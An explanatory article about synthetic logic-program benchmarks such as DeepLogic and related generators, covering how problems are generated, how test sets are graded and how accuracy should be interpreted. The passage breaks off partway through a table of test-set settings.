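# Evaluating neural reasoning on synthetic logic benchmarks: generators, graded test sets and the limits of in-distribution accuracy

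## What does a synthetic logic benchmark ask a neural network to do?

A synthetic logic benchmark is a collection of small logic problems that a computer program, the generator, writes and labels with their correct answers. Researchers use these problems to train and test neural networks, which learn a task by adjusting numerical weights to fit examples. Each problem contains some facts, some if-then rules and a statement, and the network has to say, yes or no, whether the statement follows from the facts and rules. Cingillioglu and Russo (2019) built DeepLogic, a benchmark from Imperial College London with twelve kinds of such problems, to find out how far a network can learn to reason over rules without any logic built in.

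### A program and a proof

The facts and rules of a problem together form a logic program. Here is a six-line program about who may enter an archive.

```
1  can_enter(X, Y) :- works_in(X, Y), not suspended(X).
2  suspended(X) :- lost_badge(X).
3  works_in(ben, archive).
4  works_in(ada, archive).
5  lost_badge(ben).
6  stores(archive, maps).
```

Predicates such as `works_in` and `suspended` name relations or properties. The constants `ada`, `ben`, `archive` and `maps` name particular things, while the variables, written as the capital letters `X` and `Y`, can stand for anything. A predicate's arity is the number of things it applies to, so `works_in` has arity 2 and `suspended` has arity 1. A predicate applied to its arguments, such as `lost_badge(ben)`, is an atom.

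Lines 3 to 6 are facts, which are atoms that hold without conditions. Lines 1 and 2 are rules. The sign `:-` means "if" and the comma means "and", so line 1 says that X can enter Y if X works in Y and is not suspended. The part of a rule before `:-` is its head, and the part after it is its body.

A query is an atom whose truth is in question, such as `can_enter(ada, archive)`. The program entails the query if the query follows from the program's lines. Here `not` differs slightly from negation in ordinary logic. Under negation by failure, `not suspended(ada)` holds when every attempt to prove `suspended(ada)` fails. People read railway timetables the same way when they conclude that there is no 4.15 train because none is listed.

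Prolog, a programming language made for such programs, answers queries by backward chaining. It starts at the query and works back through the rules towards the facts. For `can_enter(ada, archive)` the steps are these:

1. Prolog searches for a line whose head matches the query. The head of line 1 does, provided that X is `ada` and Y is `archive`. Matching two expressions by giving values to their variables is unification. The body of line 1 now supplies two smaller goals, `works_in(ada, archive)` and `not suspended(ada)`.
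2. For the first goal Prolog tries line 3, `works_in(ben, archive)`. The predicate and the arity agree, but `ada` and `ben` are different constants and there is no variable to absorb the difference, so the match fails. Line 4 is identical to the goal and proves it.
3. For the second goal Prolog tries to prove `suspended(ada)`. Line 2 would give it if `lost_badge(ada)` held. Only line 5 has that predicate, and it concerns Ben. The attempt fails, and so `not suspended(ada)` holds.
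4. Both goals hold, and the program entails the query.

Line 6 played no part. A line of that sort, on which the answer does not depend, is a distractor.

The same search fails for `can_enter(ben, archive)`. Ben works in the archive, but lines 2 and 5 prove that he is suspended, so the second goal fails. Adding the fact `lost_badge(ada)` would make Ada's query fail too. Under negation by failure, one short line added anywhere in the program can cancel a conclusion, which an extra premise never does in ordinary deduction.

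Unification is a strict test, which matters a good deal for neural networks. Cingillioglu's doctoral thesis, *End-to-End Neuro-Symbolic Learning of Logic-based Inference* (2022), which grew partly out of DeepLogic, describes it as a purely syntactic check. In the thesis's examples, `p(a,Y)` and `p(X,b)` unify, with X as `a` and Y as `b`, but `p(a,b)` and `p(X,X)` do not, because X cannot take two values at once. Similar spelling makes no difference, so `ada` and `adah` are as different as `ada` and `archive`.

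### Entailment as a yes-or-no classification

With C for the program (the "context") and Q for the query, Cingillioglu and Russo write the whole task as one function:

f(C, Q) = 1 if C entails Q, and 0 otherwise.

Negation by failure then becomes a subtraction, f(C, not Q) = 1 − f(C, Q). The task is binary classification, like sorting email into spam and not spam. The network takes in C and Q and produces a number between 0 and 1, which the experimenter reads as the probability that the answer is yes. Training compares that number with the correct label and adjusts the weights to reduce the error.

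Prolog computes f exactly, and Cingillioglu and Russo say that it solves all their programs. It accepts only exact matches, and it tries matching lines until it finds a proof or runs out of lines. Such a search could in principle run for ever. With the rules "p if not q" and "q if not p", for example, the search for p leads to q, which leads back to p. Cingillioglu and Russo note on a poster about the benchmark that their programs contain no recursion, which rules out such loops, so every search ends.

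The network receives the program as a string of characters, without being told that a capital letter marks a variable, that a comma means "and", or that two names must agree in every letter. It has to learn whatever it needs of these conventions from 20,000 training programs for each of the twelve tasks. It sees no proofs, and the only feedback is whether the final answer should have been 1 or 0. Prolog can already compute the answers, so the purpose is to find out whether a general learning method can learn the procedure, or something close enough to it, from examples alone.

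### Why researchers generate the problems

Cingillioglu and Russo based their design on the bAbI tasks, twenty question-answering exercises from Facebook's AI laboratory. *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (Weston, Bordes and colleagues, 2015) describes a simulator of a small world in which characters walk between rooms, pick things up and put them down. Each run produces a short story and some questions about it. In one story, John is in the playground and picks up a football, Bob goes to the kitchen, and the question is where the football is. Bob's move is included as a distraction. The simulator keeps track of every object, so it can produce the right answer automatically.

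The bAbI tasks were modelled on software testing, in which a good test checks one thing at a time. Existing reading tests required several skills at once, so a wrong answer did not show which one was missing. Failures on the bAbI tasks were easier to interpret. The strongest version of the Memory Network, a network that looks up stored sentences before it answers, averaged 93 per cent after training on 1,000 questions per task, with hints during training about which sentences mattered. On four tasks it fell short of the 95 per cent pass mark, which Weston and colleagues admit is arbitrary. They then gave it more questions, which is easy when a program writes them. The network passed the task of listing objects with 5,000 training questions and the counting task with 10,000. Even with 10,000, it failed at reasoning about positions and finding a path between rooms, and the researchers concluded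 that these two tasks require a search procedure that the network lacks. With a fixed, hand-made dataset, they would have had trouble telling whether the network failed for lack of examples or lack of a necessary procedure.

Weston and colleagues also acknowledge that a system programmed by hand might well pass their tests, but it would not have learned to do so, and they wanted to test learning.

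Synthetic benchmarks also offer exact labels. People disagree about whether one English sentence implies another, and no calculation can settle the matter. For a logic program, Cingillioglu can show the sequence of steps behind every positive answer. The labels are reliable only if the software that computes them is. Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues (2026) checked theirs in *ArgGYM*, a benchmark for defeasible reasoning, in which later information can withdraw a conclusion, much as a lost badge withdraws Ada's access. A symbolic engine computes the states against which they score answers, and a second, independently written engine reproduced every stored result across all 11,400 evaluations in the released set. They also keep the generator separate from the 1,440 problems on which they compare models, so anyone can produce new problems, which guards against models having seen the test questions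 during training.

Finally, the experimenter can change a generator's settings to lengthen the names, add distractors or deepen the proofs while leaving everything else the same. In *Reasoning Core* (2026), a suite of generators for training language models, each generator has a single numerical difficulty setting that changes quantities such as proof depth and the number of variables together.

The drawback is that the tasks are artificial. A typical bAbI task has four characters, six locations and three objects, and the whole vocabulary is 150 words. Researchers still train models on bAbI, and *Balancing Synthetic Data and Replay for Enhancing Task-Specific Capabilities* (2025) describes this small vocabulary as good for systematic evaluation but possibly a limit on generalisation. Weston and colleagues concluded that a learner that fails one of these tasks will probably fail real tasks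 that need the same kind of reasoning, but that a learner that passes them all may still be a long way from full reasoning. Their conclusion also applies to logic programs.

### What an accuracy figure is worth

Accuracy is the share of test problems on which the network's answer matches the label. Its value as evidence depends on where the test problems came from. When the same generator, with the same settings, produces both the training and the test problems, the result is in-distribution accuracy. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) gives the condition for data of any kind, which is that the training and test examples must come from indistinguishable processes. Researchers can arrange this with a generator, but with real-world data they can usually only hope that it holds.

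DeepLogic's training programs use names of one or two letters, of which there are 26 + 26² = 702. Cingillioglu counts 702 different predicate names in the training programs for the simplest task, so in-distribution test problems are new only in how they arrange familiar names.

Out-of-distribution accuracy is accuracy on problems made with different generator settings, or by a different generator, from those used in training. In the notation of *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024), the training distribution P_tr(X, Y) differs from the test distribution P_te(X, Y), where X is the problem and Y its label. According to the survey, no model can generalise to test data that bear no resemblance to the training data, so a failure out of distribution does not necessarily show that the model is flawed. This defence carries less weight for logic programs, because longer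 names and extra lines change which programs appear in the test but leave the function f the same. If `ada` is changed to `adalbertina` on every line of the archive program and in the query, Prolog runs through the same steps to the same answer. A network that gets the original right but regularly gets the renamed version wrong has learned something other than f.

The label "out-of-distribution" doesn't specify what has changed. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about reinforcement learning. DeepLogic's validation set keeps the training settings, while its three harder test sets have both longer names and more distractors.

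Accuracy should also be compared with the chance level, the accuracy that guessing would reach. If nine labels in ten were 0, a network that always answered 0 would score 0.9 without any reasoning. Cingillioglu prevents this by generating queries in pairs, one that the program entails and one that it does not. Half the labels are then 1, so random guessing and a constant answer both score 0.5.

It follows that part of any score may be luck, and under a simple assumption one can work out how much. Suppose a model solves a share k of the problems and tosses a coin for the rest. It is right on all of the first group and on half of the second:

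accuracy = k + (1 − k)/2 = (1 + k)/2, and so k = 2 × accuracy − 1.

The best network in the DeepLogic paper had an average accuracy of 0.91 over the twelve tasks on the mildest of the three harder test sets, which gives k = 0.82. Of every hundred problems, it got nine wrong and, by the same calculation, guessed another nine correctly and solved the other 82. Its accuracy on one of the tasks was 0.50, where k is zero.

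Other fields use the same correction. *FactoryBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand industrial machines, converts a raw score s into 2s − 1 wherever the chance level is one half. Examiners have long made an equivalent correction by deducting marks for wrong answers. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026), a study of marking schemes for language models, describes the usual penalty of 1/(n − 1) for a wrong answer among n options, so that a blind guess scores zero on average. With two options the penalty is one point, and 0.91 − 0.09 is again 0.82. For models that answer every question on the same yes-or-no test, the correction doubles the differences between their scores but does not change their order, so a fall of ten points in accuracy is a fall of twenty points in k.

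The weak part of the calculation is the assumption that the network guesses at random when it cannot prove a query. It may do better than chance if some surface property of the problem, such as the number of rules, correlates with the label. Suppose such a property let it answer 80 per cent of the unsolved problems correctly. Then 0.91 = k + 0.8 × (1 − k), and k drops from 0.82 to 0.55 for the same accuracy.

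## How does a generator make logic programs with known answers?

DeepLogic's generator has a separate procedure for each of its twelve tasks, and each procedure follows a fixed template. The procedure writes the few lines that determine the answer, writes one true and one false query about them, and adds distractors to the program. It chooses the names, the arity of the atoms (1 or 2) and a few smaller details at random. Because the template determines the answer, a solver only has to confirm it.

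### The twelve templates

Following the bAbI tasks, Cingillioglu and Russo test one kind of inference at a time, so each program contains the simplest rules that require it. The table gives a minimal program for every task, with made-up one-letter names and no distractors.

| Task | Lines that settle the answer | True query | False query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | `p(a).` | `p(a)` | `p(b)` |
| Unification | `p(X,X).` | `p(a,a)` | `p(a,b)` |
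| One step | `p(X) :- q(X).` `q(a).` | `p(a)` | `p(b)` |
| Two steps | `p(X) :- q(X).` `q(X) :- r(X).` `r(a).` | `p(a)` | `p(b)` |
| Three steps | `p(X) :- q(X).` `q(X) :- r(X).` `r(X) :- s(X).` `s(a).` | `p(a)` | `p(b)` |
| AND | `p(X,Y) :- q(X), r(Y).` `q(a).` `r(b).` | `p(a,b)` | `p(b,b)` |
| OR | `p(X) :- q(X).` `p(X) :- r(X).` `p(a).` `q(b).` | `p(b)` | `p(c)` |
| Transitivity | `p(X,Y) :- q(X,Z), r(Z,Y).` `q(a,b).` `r(b,c).` | `p(a,c)` | `p(a,b)` |
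| One step, negated | `p(X) :- not q(X).` `q(a).` | `p(b)` | `p(a)` |
| Two steps, negated | `p(X) :- not q(X).` `q(X) :- r(X).` `r(a).` | `p(b)` | `p(a)` |
| AND, one atom negated | `p(X,Y) :- not q(X), r(Y).` `q(a).` `r(b).` | `p(b,b)` | `p(a,b)` |
| OR, one rule negated | `p(X) :- not q(X).` `p(X) :- r(X).` `p(a).` `q(b).` | `p(c)` | `p(b)` |

A query in the Facts task is true if the program contains that exact atom. To make a query false, the generator randomly picks one of three ways: a constant doesn't match, the predicate doesn't match, or the program contains nothing like the query. A query can also fail for several reasons at once. The same failures occur in the later tasks because every chain of rules ends in a fact.

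In the deduction tasks, each rule has one atom in its body and contains only variables. When the atoms have arity 2, the generator occasionally swaps the variables, as in `p(X,Y) :- q(Y,X)`. It can do this in any rule in the chain or in none. If it never did, a network could ignore the variables and copy the two constants from the query down to the fact in their original order. Because of the swaps, a query can be false even when it has the right constants, since they may be in the wrong order.

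The AND task has two goals to prove, and the generator picks one at random to fail. The OR task has three ways to prove the query, two rules and a fact, and the query is false only if all three fail. A convincing false case is harder to build for transitivity, because the rule contains a variable, `Z`, that is not in the query, and the same constant has to replace it in both places. In Cingillioglu and Russo's printed sample, the rule for `f(A,W)` needs `q(A,P)` and `d(P,W)`. For the false query `f(d,g)`, the program contains `q(d,m)` and `d(n,g)`, which each match one condition, but `P` cannot be both `m` and `n`.

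Under negation by failure, these failed proofs can make a query true. In the negated one-step and two-step tasks, the generator puts `not` before the body of the first rule, so the true query is the one whose chain breaks. In the table, `p(b)` holds because nothing proves `q(b)`, and `p` would also hold for a constant that appears nowhere in the program, whereas in the Facts task an unfamiliar constant makes the query false. A network therefore cannot solve all twelve tasks with a single shortcut such as answering no to anything unfamiliar, though it could still use a separate shortcut for each template.

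Cingillioglu and Russo keep the language of the programs small. They exclude function symbols, which would allow terms such as `mother(mother(ada))` to grow without limit, and they never use variables in queries. They have made the generation script public. The settings Cingillioglu lists for it include the number of programs, the number of distractors, the lengths of constant, predicate and variable names, and the number of steps in a deduction chain.

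### A two-step program by hand

Cingillioglu describes a minimal program for the task, and the generator then adds irrelevant rules to it. The example below builds a program for the two-step task in the same order.

1. Draw an arity and some names of one or two letters. Say the arity is 2, the predicates are `kd`, `m` and `tz`, and the constants are `e` and `ru`.
2. Write the chain, deciding for each rule whether to swap its variables. Here the swap falls on the first rule:

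```
kd(X, Y) :- m(Y, X).
m(A, B) :- tz(A, B).
```

3. Choose the true query, `kd(e, ru)`, and follow it down the chain to find the fact it needs. The first rule turns it into `m(ru, e)` and the second into `tz(ru, e)`, so the program gets the line `tz(ru, e).`
4. Choose a way for the other query to fail. The swap makes one available at no cost, because `kd(ru, e)` leads to `tz(e, ru)`, which the program does not contain.
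5. Add two distractors of random form, with predicates that occur nowhere in the chain. `bo(C) :- not v(C).` and `g(w, w).` will do.

With its lines in random order, the finished problem is this:

```
g(w, w).
m(A, B) :- tz(A, B).
kd(X, Y) :- m(Y, X).
bo(C) :- not v(C).
tz(ru, e).

? kd(e, ru)    1
? kd(ru, e)    0
```

The query `kd(e, w)` fails on a constant, since it needs `tz(w, e)`, but step 4 could have made it fail on the predicate instead. In the two-step sample of Cingillioglu and Russo, for example, the false query needs `g(k,s)` and the program has `e(k,s)`, with the right constants but the wrong predicate. Cingillioglu and Russo also shuffle the lines of each program repeatedly during training, so a network cannot learn that the useful rules come first.

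The label comes from what Cingillioglu calls a direct argument, which identifies the facts the query needs and checks whether the program contains them. Backward chaining then verifies the result. For `kd(e, ru)`, both methods end at `tz(ru, e)`.

Writing one true and one false query for each program balances the labels and prevents a network from predicting them from the program alone. Features of the program, such as its number of lines or how often `not` occurs in it, are the same for both queries, so a network that ignored the query would give both the same answer and score exactly 0.5. Any clue to the label must come from how the query relates to the program.

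### What the templates cost

DeepLogic's twelve standard tasks cannot produce the archive program, because its query has two goals, one of them negated, and the negated goal depends on a further rule about lost badges. The negated AND task has two goals, but plain facts settle each of them. The negated two-step task has a rule beneath the negation, but only one goal above it. None of the tasks combines these two features, although Prolog programmers routinely do. Cingillioglu mentions that the source code includes examples of mixing the classes, so a user of the script could remove this limit.

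The three-step task contains little logic. Suppose that all atoms in a chain have the same arity, as they do in the printed samples. With arity 1 there is one possible chain. With arity 2 each of the three rules either swaps its variables or does not, which gives at most 2³ = 8 more. Two swaps cancel each other, so these nine chains reduce to three cases for the answer: one constant, two constants in the same order, and two constants in reverse order. But each chain has four predicates, and with 702 names to choose from, there are 702 × 701 × 700 × 699 ways to name them, or about 240 billion. A training set of 20,000 such programs will therefore contain hardly any repeats, even though it consists of the same few chains with different names and random distractors.

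Cingillioglu and Russo found a sign that networks fit the particular templates in their training data. Networks that had learned facts, unification and one-step deduction had no advantage on two-step deduction. They suggest that a network trained on one step learns to look specifically for a fact such as `p(a)` to complete the task. With two steps, it must instead match another rule and repeat the process, which a procedure like Prolog's could do without any change.

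The distractors are also limited because they always use predicates that the query doesn't depend on. A solver could trace the query's predicates through the rules and delete every line it didn't reach without losing anything it needs. Irrelevant lines in real rule sets are harder to dismiss. They include rules with the right head that don't lead to a proof, and facts with the right predicate but the wrong person, such as Ben's employment when the question is about Ada. DeepLogic has such decoys only where lines written for one query of a pair interfere with the other. No number of DeepLogic distractors can reverse an answer, whereas the single fact `lost_badge(ada)` does so in the archive example.

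In return, the experimenter can add as many distractors as the test needs without recomputing any labels. The number of steps stays the same, because no added line can create a shorter proof of the query. A wrong answer can also help show which kind of inference failed, as in bAbI. Generators that allow more varied logic have to get these benefits another way or do without them.

### Drawing the rules and solving for the answer

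The simplest way to avoid templates is to draw facts and rules at random and compute the answers with a solver. AllenAI's *ruletaker*, the code behind a widely used collection of reasoning problems in English, generates sets of facts and rules together with statements to test. It then gets the labels from Problog, a relative of Prolog that can also handle probabilities. Randomly drawn rules can share predicates, so dead ends and distractors appear without anyone designing them, and a line that matters to one query may be a distractor for the next.

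The designer chooses the form of the rules, but the answers are left to chance and tend to fall on one side. In the archive program there are four constants and therefore sixteen possible queries of the form `can_enter(X, Y)`, of which exactly one is true. If test queries were picked at random, always answering "no" would score about 94 per cent. Proof depth is also left to chance, so anyone who wants balanced labels or a spread of depths has to measure both afterwards and discard most of the output. Rule-Priority sampling works this way, drawing the rules first and then working out the answers, while Label-Priority sampling fixes the truth values first and then draws rules that agree with them.

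### Planting a proof

Other generators also start from the proof, as DeepLogic does, but build it to a requested depth. *LogiNumSynth* (2025), which produces problems combining logic with arithmetic, works backward from the query. It picks a rule that would yield the query, then repeats the process for each of that rule's premises. At the requested depth it stops and writes the remaining supports into the problem as facts and rules. This method controls the answer and the depth of the planted proof, and it allows far more varied proof shapes than DeepLogic. If the rest of the program shares predicates with the planted proof, however, a shorter proof may exist, so the planted depth can overstate how much reasoning the problem requires.

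Juran, Kachler and Sileo (2026), in *Certify What You Plant*, add a check to this design. Their program also builds backward, fitting a rule to each open goal by unification, and then adds fresh constants and distractors. A solver computes the label. The program then works out which inference steps occur in every possible proof under a stated set of inference rules. If a planned step is avoidable, the program discards the problem, records the pattern that allowed the shortcut, and never builds that pattern again. For propositional logic and logic with one-place predicates, generating a problem with 20 to 60 requested steps took 0.03 to 0.34 seconds and almost always succeeded.

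This check lets Juran and colleagues use better distractors, including near misses, which are derivations that would reach the goal if the program had one more premise. The solver will detect any that accidentally prove the goal. DeepLogic's method of making distractors has no such safeguard and avoids accidental proofs by keeping the predicates separate. Each problem from the newer generator also comes with a certificate listing the proof and its unavoidable steps, which a separate program re-verifies.

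### Constraint programming

Dilkas and Belle (2020) study probabilistic logic programs, in which a rule or fact holds with a given probability. They found that researchers usually tested an inference algorithm for such programs on one to four datasets. To get a wider range, *Generating Random Logic Programs Using Constraint Programming* treats a program as a template with blanks, such as the predicate in a rule's head or the second argument of an atom. Each blank has a list of permitted values, and constraints forbid certain combinations. A constraint solver fills in the blanks at random and undoes choices that break a constraint.

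The user states the predicates with their arities, the variables and constants, the maximum number of rules and facts, and the maximum size of a rule's body. The solver represents a body as a tree in which an atom has no children, a negation has one, and an "and" or "or" has at least two. The body of the archive's first rule, `works_in(X, Y), not suspended(X)`, has four nodes: the "and", the atom `works_in`, the negation, and the atom `suspended` beneath it. Because trees can nest, the solver also produces bodies such as "not P, or else both Q and P", which no DeepLogic template contains.

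Some of the constraints prevent the solver from writing the same program twice under different variable names. Take a two-place predicate `p`, one constant `a` and two variables. Apart from renaming, an atom can then have five forms:

`p(a,a)`, `p(a,X)`, `p(X,a)`, `p(X,X)`, `p(X,Y)`.

`p(Y,X)` means the same as `p(X,Y)`, so the solver excludes it by requiring variables to appear in a fixed order. Dilkas and Belle extended this kind of counting to whole programs and derived a formula for how many there should be. The formula matched the solver's output in all 1,032 settings they compared. Few benchmark generators have such a direct check that they produce every intended item exactly once.

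Another constraint concerns negation. In a program's dependency graph, an arrow runs from each predicate to those whose rules mention it, and the arrow is negative if the mention falls under a "not". In the archive program, a positive arrow runs from `works_in` to `can_enter` and a negative one from `suspended` to `can_enter`. A program is stratified if no cycle of arrows includes a negative one, and a stratified program gives a unique answer to every query. The pair "p if not q" and "q if not p" is not stratified, because its two negative arrows form a cycle. DeepLogic's templates are stratified because they have no cycles, whereas Dilkas and Belle allow recursion and exclude only cycles that include a negative arrow.

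They also let the user declare two predicates independent, which means that the rules and facts needed to define one have nothing in common with those needed to define the other. By this definition, a DeepLogic distractor is a line whose predicates are independent of the query's. The template makes every distractor independent in this way, whereas a tester using the constraint model could require independence for some pairs of predicates and let the rest interact.

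The method is fast for small programs. Of 399,360 runs, 97.7 per cent finished in under a second, and only four reached the sixty-second limit. Large rule bodies slowed it down most, because many large trees cannot be filled in without creating a negative cycle or a forbidden dependency.

As the query for each program, Dilkas and Belle take a random fact that the program does not state. This is good enough for timing algorithms, but the user cannot control whether the answer is yes. The programs also do not come from any simple distribution, because the solver's constraints and restarts shape the result even though it chooses at random. Dilkas and Belle leave open how their method could provide such a distribution. The distribution matters more for testing networks than for timing solvers, since an accuracy figure always refers to some distribution of problems.

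In their own experiment, they timed six inference methods on thousands of generated programs and found that none ran faster when large parts of a program were independent of one another. The methods spent time on distractors, material that was plainly irrelevant to the query. Distractors therefore affect only how long a symbolic solver takes, but they can make a neural network answer incorrectly.

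### A grammar tied to a theorem prover

Sileo (2024), in *Scaling Synthetic Logical Reasoning Datasets with Context-Sensitive Declarative Grammars*, argues that proof-first generators sacrifice breadth in both language and reasoning to reach great depth, and that each needs its own code for making proofs. His generator, Unigram, uses a grammar instead. Each grammar rule describes one kind of statement and how to write it in both simplified English and TPTP, a standard notation for theorem provers. Unigram builds a sentence by filling its blanks from left to right with random rules of the right type. Constraints prevent unwanted results, such as "Mary likes Mary".

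A problem consists of 1 to 32 such sentences as premises and one more as a hypothesis. An existing theorem prover, Vampire, supplies the label. With P for the premises taken together and H for the hypothesis, the definitions are these:

- entailment, if P and not-H cannot both be true
- contradiction, if P and H cannot both be true
- neutral, in all other cases.

This is ordinary logic without negation by failure, so a statement is not false just because it can't be proved. In the archive program, `can_enter(ada, archive)` would be neutral, because the program contains no statement that Ada still has her badge.

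Random premises are seldom related to a random hypothesis, so neutral problems outnumber the others by an order of magnitude. To balance the labels, Sileo trains a simple classifier on 1,000 problems to guess the label from how often each logical operator occurs, then discards the neutral problems it recognises most confidently. By this crude measure, the remaining neutral problems resemble the rest. He also caps the number of problems whose proofs use only a few premises, which would otherwise dominate. The method can't generate a problem of a chosen depth, so getting one of depth eight means sampling until one turns up. It also doesn't plant a proof, so there are no planned steps to confirm with a check like that of Juran and colleagues.

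Sileo compared generator designs by training a small language model, DeBERTa, on 40,000 problems from each of several generators and testing it on FOLIO, a set of logic problems written by people. Without synthetic training the model scored 49.5 per cent. Training on problems from LogicNLI, an earlier generator that builds proofs, raised the score to 50.5. When Sileo used his own method to generate problems from the LogicNLI grammar, the score was 57.4, and with his larger grammar it was 64.4. About half of the improvement over LogicNLI therefore seems to come from the generation method and half from the wider range of statements. When the model was afterwards also trained on FOLIO's own problems, it scored 69.3 with LogicNLI, 71.3 with the regenerated version and 78.2 with the larger grammar, so the grammar accounted for most of the gain. Every figure is the average of only two runs, so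 the two-point difference between LogicNLI and the regenerated version may be noise, but the seven-point gap between the smaller and larger grammars appears in both comparisons.

Combining two designs gave the highest score. A larger version of the model reached 63.4 per cent on FOLIO after training on Unigram's problems, 60.9 per cent after training on FLD, a corpus of planted proofs, and 78.2 per cent after training on both. Some of the gain may be due to the combined run using 100,000 Unigram problems, against 40,000 in the Unigram-only run. But more of the same data seems unlikely to explain all of a gain of about fifteen points. The result also fits Sileo's complaint about proof-first generators, whose deeper proofs make up for the shallow ones his own grammar tends to produce.

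## How are the test sets graded from easy to hard?

Cingillioglu and Russo test their networks on four sets of DeepLogic programs, called validation, easy, medium and hard. Each set has 10,000 programs for each of the twelve tasks. From one set to the next, they raise the maximum length of a name and the number of distractors in the generator's settings, and keep the templates the same. An earlier version of their paper had only one test set, generated with the training settings, and the best network averaged 0.97 on it.

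### Names and distractors in DeepLogic

The table lists the settings, along with some figures from Cingillioglu, who counted the predicate names in the Facts task.

| Set | Longest name (letters) | Distractors per program | Possible names | Different predicate names in the Facts task | Average length of a predicate name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training and validation | 2 | 2 | 702 | 702 | 1.96 |
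| Easy | 4 | 4 | 475,254 | 29,074 | 3.58 |
| Medium | 8 | 8 | about 2 × 10¹¹ | 78,932 | 5.62 |
| Hard | 12 | 12 | about 10¹⁷ | 121,835 | 7.63 |

The number of possible names follows from the alphabet. There are 26ⁿ names of exactly n letters, so the names of up to n letters number

26 + 26² + … + 26ⁿ = (26ⁿ⁺¹ − 26)/25.

The values in the distractor column have to be inferred. In the paper, Cingillioglu and Russo give the four name lengths and mention alongside them that they add irrelevant rules, but don't make clear whether the same four numbers apply to both. In slides from March 2019, Cingillioglu writes of "4, 8 and 12 characters and irrelevant rules", which suggests that they do.

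Cingillioglu's thesis allows two checks. One is to count the lines in its sample programs for the Facts task that have nothing in common with either query. The hard sample has twelve such lines out of thirteen, and the remaining line proves the true query. The medium sample has eight out of ten. Of the other two, one proves the true query and one repeats the constant of the false query under a different predicate. The training sample has two out of six, and the other four share a predicate or constants with a query.

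The other check uses the total number of predicate symbols in each set, which is 70,140 with the training settings and 89,883, 129,997 and 170,077 in the other three. If each set has 10,000 programs, the average program has 7.0, 9.0, 13.0 and 17.0 predicate symbols, each five more than the corresponding name length of 2, 4, 8 or 12. The number of distractors is therefore almost certainly the same as the name length in each set.

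Machine-learning researchers usually use a validation set to monitor a network or choose between versions of it, but in DeepLogic it is also the only set that measures in-distribution accuracy. A network can have seen at most 702 of the 29,074 predicate names in the easy Facts programs during training, so at least 97.6 per cent are new to it. The easy set is therefore already out of distribution, and a network that scores badly on it may not have failed at anything a person would call easy.

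The limits of 4, 8 and 12 letters are maximums, and average lengths are well below them. The hard sample includes the predicates `u` and `yg` alongside `gzrztdniska`, so some names in a hard program can be as short as those in training. In the same sample, the network has to notice that `pwuwknime(bklalabjr)` is among the thirteen lines and that `womjgn(tourwsvjew,ihiro)` is not. A person would find this more tedious than the validation version, which has names like those in `ap(vq,u)`, but the logic is the same. The three-step task also needs three steps in every set.

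Symbol length and distractor count rise together, and their effects on input size multiply. Facts programs in the hard set have 2.4 times as many predicate symbols as those generated with the training settings, and each symbol is 3.9 times as long on average, so the total number of letters in predicates is more than nine times as large. Four name lengths and four distractor counts allow sixteen combinations, but the four sets cover only those in which both increase together. If accuracy falls from easy to medium, these sets cannot show whether longer names or extra distractors caused it, although Cingillioglu and Russo varied name length by itself in a separate experiment.

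### Formulas in groups of four

In *Can Neural Networks Understand Logical Entailment?*, Evans, Saxton and colleagues (2018) call problems "easy" if they have the same settings as the training data. Their DeepMind benchmark uses propositional logic, in which letters such as `p` and `q` stand for statements and operators such as "and", "or" and "not" combine them into formulas. In each problem, the network has to decide whether one formula, A, entails another, B.

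Here A entails B if B is true in every situation in which A is true, where a situation is a choice of true or false for each letter. So `p and q` entails `q`, but `q or r` does not entail `r`, because `q` might be true while `r` is false. The simplest way to check is with a truth table, which has one row for each situation. With n letters it has 2ⁿ rows, so each extra letter doubles the work in the worst case. The number of letters is therefore a natural measure of difficulty, which DeepLogic lacks.

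If a generator simply draws pairs of formulas and works out the labels, the true pairs and the false pairs look different on the surface. A formula with many "or"s, for example, is true in most situations, and so other formulas entail it more often. A network could learn to count "or"s in B and score well without comparing B with A at all. Evans and colleagues prevent this by looking for four formulas at a time, A₁, B₁, A₂ and B₂, such that A₁ entails B₁ and A₂ entails B₂, but A₁ does not entail B₂ and A₂ does not entail B₁. Their own small example is this:

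| | B₁: `p or q` | B₂: `not q` |
|---|---|---|
| A₁: `p` | entailed | not entailed |
| A₂: `not p and not q` | not entailed | entailed |

To find such groups, they first collect pairs in which A entails B, using a standard solver to confirm that A and "not B" cannot both be true. They then search the collection for two pairs in which neither A entails the other pair's B.

Each formula now appears in one true problem and one false problem, so a network that looked at only one of the two formulas would be right half the time. DeepLogic's pairs of queries protect only against a network that looks at just the program, because the program appears with both labels but each query has only one. In the sample for the unification task, the true query is `o(d,d)` and the false query is `o(b,d)`, so the pair can be answered without reading the program by checking whether the two constants are the same.

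The groups also defeat a slightly cleverer shortcut. Suppose a model gives each formula a score s of its own and answers yes whenever the two scores add up to more than some threshold. For any group of four,

[s(A₁) + s(B₁)] + [s(A₂) + s(B₂)] = [s(A₁) + s(B₂)] + [s(A₂) + s(B₁)].

The left side is the total for the two true problems and the right side is the total for the two false ones. To get all four right, the model would need both sums on the left to be above the threshold and both on the right to be at or below it, which would make the left total larger. Since the totals are equal, the model can get at most three right, so its accuracy cannot exceed 75 per cent.

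Evans and colleagues also remove from the validation and test sets every problem that differs from a training problem only in its letters. They find these problems by converting the formulas to a notation that replaces letters with numbers, which makes renamed copies identical. For example, if `p` and `not q and p` form a training problem, `r` and `not s and r` cannot form a test problem. A similar filter would remove most of DeepLogic's validation set, because the three-step programs reduce to nine chains once names and distractors are ignored, and all nine appear in training.

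### Five test sets and their scores

The next table gives the settings that Evans and colleagues chose for each set and the average contents of the problems that resulted.

| Set | Problems | Letters (setting) | Operators (setting) | Letters (average) | Operators (average) | Truth-table rows (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 100,000 | 1–10 | 1–10 | 4.5 | 5.3 | 52 |
| Validation | 5,000 | 1–10 | 1–10 | 5.1 | 6.8 | 76 |
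| Easy | 5,000 | 1–10 | 1–10 | 5.2 | 6.9 | 81 |
| Hard | 5,000 | 5–10 | 15–20 | 5.8 | 17.4 | 184 |
| Big | 5,000 | 1–20 | 10–30 | 8.0 | 20.9 | 3,311 |
| Massive | 2,230 | 20–26 | 20–30 in each formula | 18.4 | 49.4 | 848,570 |
| Exam | 100 | none | none | 2.4 | 3.9 | 6 |

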